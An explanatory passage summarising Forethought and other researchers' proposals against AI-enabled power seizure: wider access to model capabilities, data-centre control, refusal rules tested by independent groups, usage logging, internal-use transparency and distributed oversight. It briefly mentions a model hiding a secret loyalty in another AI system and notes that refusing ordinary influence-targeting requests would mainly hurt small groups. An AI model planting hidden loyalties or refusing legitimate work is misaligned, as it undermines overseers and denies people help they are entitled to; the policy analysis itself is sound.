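Forethought recommends that developers share AI models' strategic and general intellectual abilities with the public where that is safe, and otherwise at least with auditors, oversight bodies and both the executive and legislative branches of government. A legislature with AI as good as a company's could check the company's claims about a draft rule and look for the loophole it hoped to use. Wide access would reduce a lead in mapping, but not a lead in money or contacts.

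Wide access can also conflict with other safety measures. Barnett wants governments to keep AI chips in a small number of large data centres, where inspectors can monitor them, and to avoid the release of dangerous models. But Stead and Hobbs list uneven access to chips and data centres among the ways a few actors could gain power. Barnett proposes letting people use the chips remotely through cloud services. That spreads the benefits, but whoever controls the data centres can still cut people off.

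Developers could also train models to refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully. Forethought proposes writing this rule into the documents that set out how a model should behave, then having several independent groups try to get around it. Such a model could refuse to plan a coup or to hide a secret loyalty in another AI system. The rule would be much harder to apply to influence targeting, which is usually legal. A request to list the undecided members of a committee looks the same whether it comes from a food bank or from someone weakening the rules on military AI. A model that refused both would hurt small groups most, because large ones can pay people to draw up the list.

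A single request may reveal little, so Forethought suggests that developers keep logs and review patterns of use over many sessions. This might catch a long campaign to remove checks on one official's power. The logs would also give an AI company a record of its critics' political plans, so someone outside the company would need to control access to them. Reviewing the company's own use of its models would not expose outsiders' plans, and its executives are the people most likely to have unrestricted access to the strongest models.

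That makes transparency about internal use especially relevant. In April 2025, Forethought noted that nothing required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. It recommends that companies share information about those capabilities and how they use their computing power. Hadshar also suggests stronger protection for whistleblowers. For lobbying, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much AI is used to turn one kind of power into another. A government could start by asking on lobbying disclosure forms whether a company had used an unreleased model to choose targets or plan its approach. Companies might lie, but investigators and whistleblowers could then expose a specific false statement.

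A leader who is seizing power might remove these safeguards, but Forethought replies that some are difficult for one person to remove. For instance, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would object if a company stopped sharing information they relied on. Safeguards could also prevent easy opportunities from arising, which may be enough to stop people who would take power only if it were easy.

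Hadshar warns that a safeguard against one actor may empower another. More government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power, but may make it easier for the officials who oversee them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem with redistribution. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, people depend less on the companies and more on the state. Oversight is therefore safer when no single office controls it. If a president's appointees could inspect a company's models but Congress, the courts and independent auditors could not, the president would have privileged access.
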